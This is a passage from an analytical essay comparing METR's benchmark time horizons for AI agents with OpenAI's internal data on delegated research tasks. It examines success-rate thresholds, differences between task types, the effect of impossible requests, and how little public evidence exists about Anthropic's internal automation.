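The next table applies this to METR's 27 hours and the October curve for OpenAI. The slope of METR's new curve isn't known here, so the 80% rows use the slopes of two older models.

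| Success rate | Time horizon from METR's data | OpenAI's time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 2.2 hours | about 12 |
| 80%, with GPT-5's slope | 5.1 hours | 16 minutes | about 19 |
| 80%, with Opus 4.5's slope | 2.5 hours | 16 minutes | about 9 |

In this table, the choice of success rate changes the gap by less than a factor of two, while replacing the extrapolated frontier with METR's measurement changes it far more. The success rate would matter more if the benchmark curve were steeper. For example, if a model's 80% time horizon were a third of its 27-hour 50% time horizon, the ratio at 80% would be about 33, the same as Naam's figure for matched models.

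The 50% time horizons can be compared more simply, without fitting a curve. Agents succeeded on nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% time horizon is probably around two to four hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is roughly 7 to 14 times as long.

That range does not account for errors in METR's human times. If those errors moved the time horizon to 18 or 40 hours, the ratio could be anywhere from 4.5 to 20, and an error as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered would widen the range further. The calculation for Google is even weaker. If Google's internal curve had the same slope as OpenAI's, nine minutes at 80% success would correspond to about 73 minutes at 50%, and METR's 27 hours would be 22 times as long.

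People who want to delegate work have good reason to care about the 80% figure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. Both success rates are useful, but an 80% time horizon of 12 minutes is much more uncertain than a 50% time horizon of two hours, and it depends more on the kinds of requests people make.

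### Differences between the tasks

Measuring both in human hours removes agent speed from the comparison and makes the other differences easier to see. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, whereas a researcher at OpenAI can write a one-line request and expect to clarify it later. If the agent guesses wrong and the researcher then explains, OpenAI counts an intervention, and the task no longer counts as completed without help. METR's agents don't get help either, but they need it less because their instructions are complete.

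Training methods may also favour benchmark tasks. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes long to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models could therefore have long time horizons on METR's suite and much shorter ones on research tasks that a person estimates would take the same number of hours.

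The kind of work can make as large a difference as the gap Naam reports. In OpenAI's data, the success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code. On the October curve, a fall that large corresponds to a task about 39 times as long. Some of the difference may come from length, because OpenAI's rates by kind of work cover tasks of different lengths. Still, the same agent could have a time horizon many times longer on a benchmark made up mostly of monitoring training runs than on one made up mostly of writing inference and serving code.

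Human task time can also be unclear for monitoring. Someone who checks on a 12-hour training run may do less than half an hour of work but have to be available all day. The task is too short for both published bands if the classifier counts only the work, and too long if it counts the whole run.

The estimates of human time probably also assume people who know the code to different degrees. METR times contractors who are new to the code. If OpenAI's classifier bases its estimates on a researcher who works with the code every day, it might estimate two hours for a task that METR would estimate at four. OpenAI's time horizon would then appear half as long as it would under METR's assumption, and a ratio of 12 would fall to 6. Errors in a model's estimates could raise or lower the ratio.

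#### Requests that nobody could complete

Real requests can be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that came from a bug, or to analyse files that somebody has deleted. If a share *z* of requests is impossible and the agent succeeds on a share *p* of the others, its overall success rate is

(1 − z) × p

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of 48 minutes on possible tasks. The table shows how impossible requests would change the measured horizons.

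| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 h | 48 min |
| 5% | 3 h 32 min | 35 min |
| 10% | 3 h 5 min | 22 min |
| 15% | 2 h 39 min | 10 min |
| 20% | 2 h 13 min | none |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the 50% time horizon falls by about a third and the 80% time horizon falls by almost four fifths. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't exceed 80% success even on the shortest tasks, so it has no 80% time horizon. A ceiling like this also flattens the fitted curve as agents improve, which may be one reason OpenAI's 80% time horizon barely rose between March and October.

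OpenAI's figures put some limit on this explanation. Agents succeeded on 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible. The limit is much looser for inference and serving code, where agents failed 75% of the time, so up to 75% of those requests could have been impossible.

Whether to count impossible requests depends on the question. Naam wants to know how much agents achieve in real work, where people do make such requests, so including them is reasonable. A comparison of agents' ability with people's should leave them out or test people on the same requests, since a person would fail them too. A classifier may also record a failure when an agent discovers that the files are missing and says so, even though that report is useful.

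### Whether Anthropic is far ahead

Results from OpenAI and Google may not represent the best that agents can do in real use. If Anthropic's researchers were getting much more from their agents, the gap between Anthropic's internal time horizon and METR's figures could be smaller. Naam's article uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has, which Naam criticises.

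According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't be compared with OpenAI's rates, which count only successes without human intervention and are broken down by task length. Claude could reach 26% by doing many half-hour tasks well or a few long ones.

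Outside evidence is also limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't tell from the public evidence, including Naam's ratios, whether Anthropic's agents finish longer tasks than OpenAI's.

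Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts Naam disputes, predict that AI will probably become able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. They name METR's assessment of Anthropic as their biggest source of evidence, and they also extrapolate from self-reported gains in researchers' productivity and from Anthropic's automation levels. A shorter time horizon at OpenAI would be some evidence against their prediction, but METR's assessment of Anthropic would still support it.

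OpenAI could resolve several of these questions with its own records. It could run its October agents on the tasks that researchers delegated in March, which would hold the mix of work fixed. Engineers could then review a random sample of the failures, mark the requests that nobody could have completed, and estimate how long a person would have needed for the rest. METR could also run its new suite on the agent that OpenAI's researchers use and publish the agent's 80% time horizon, which would remove the need to estimate it from an ECI score.
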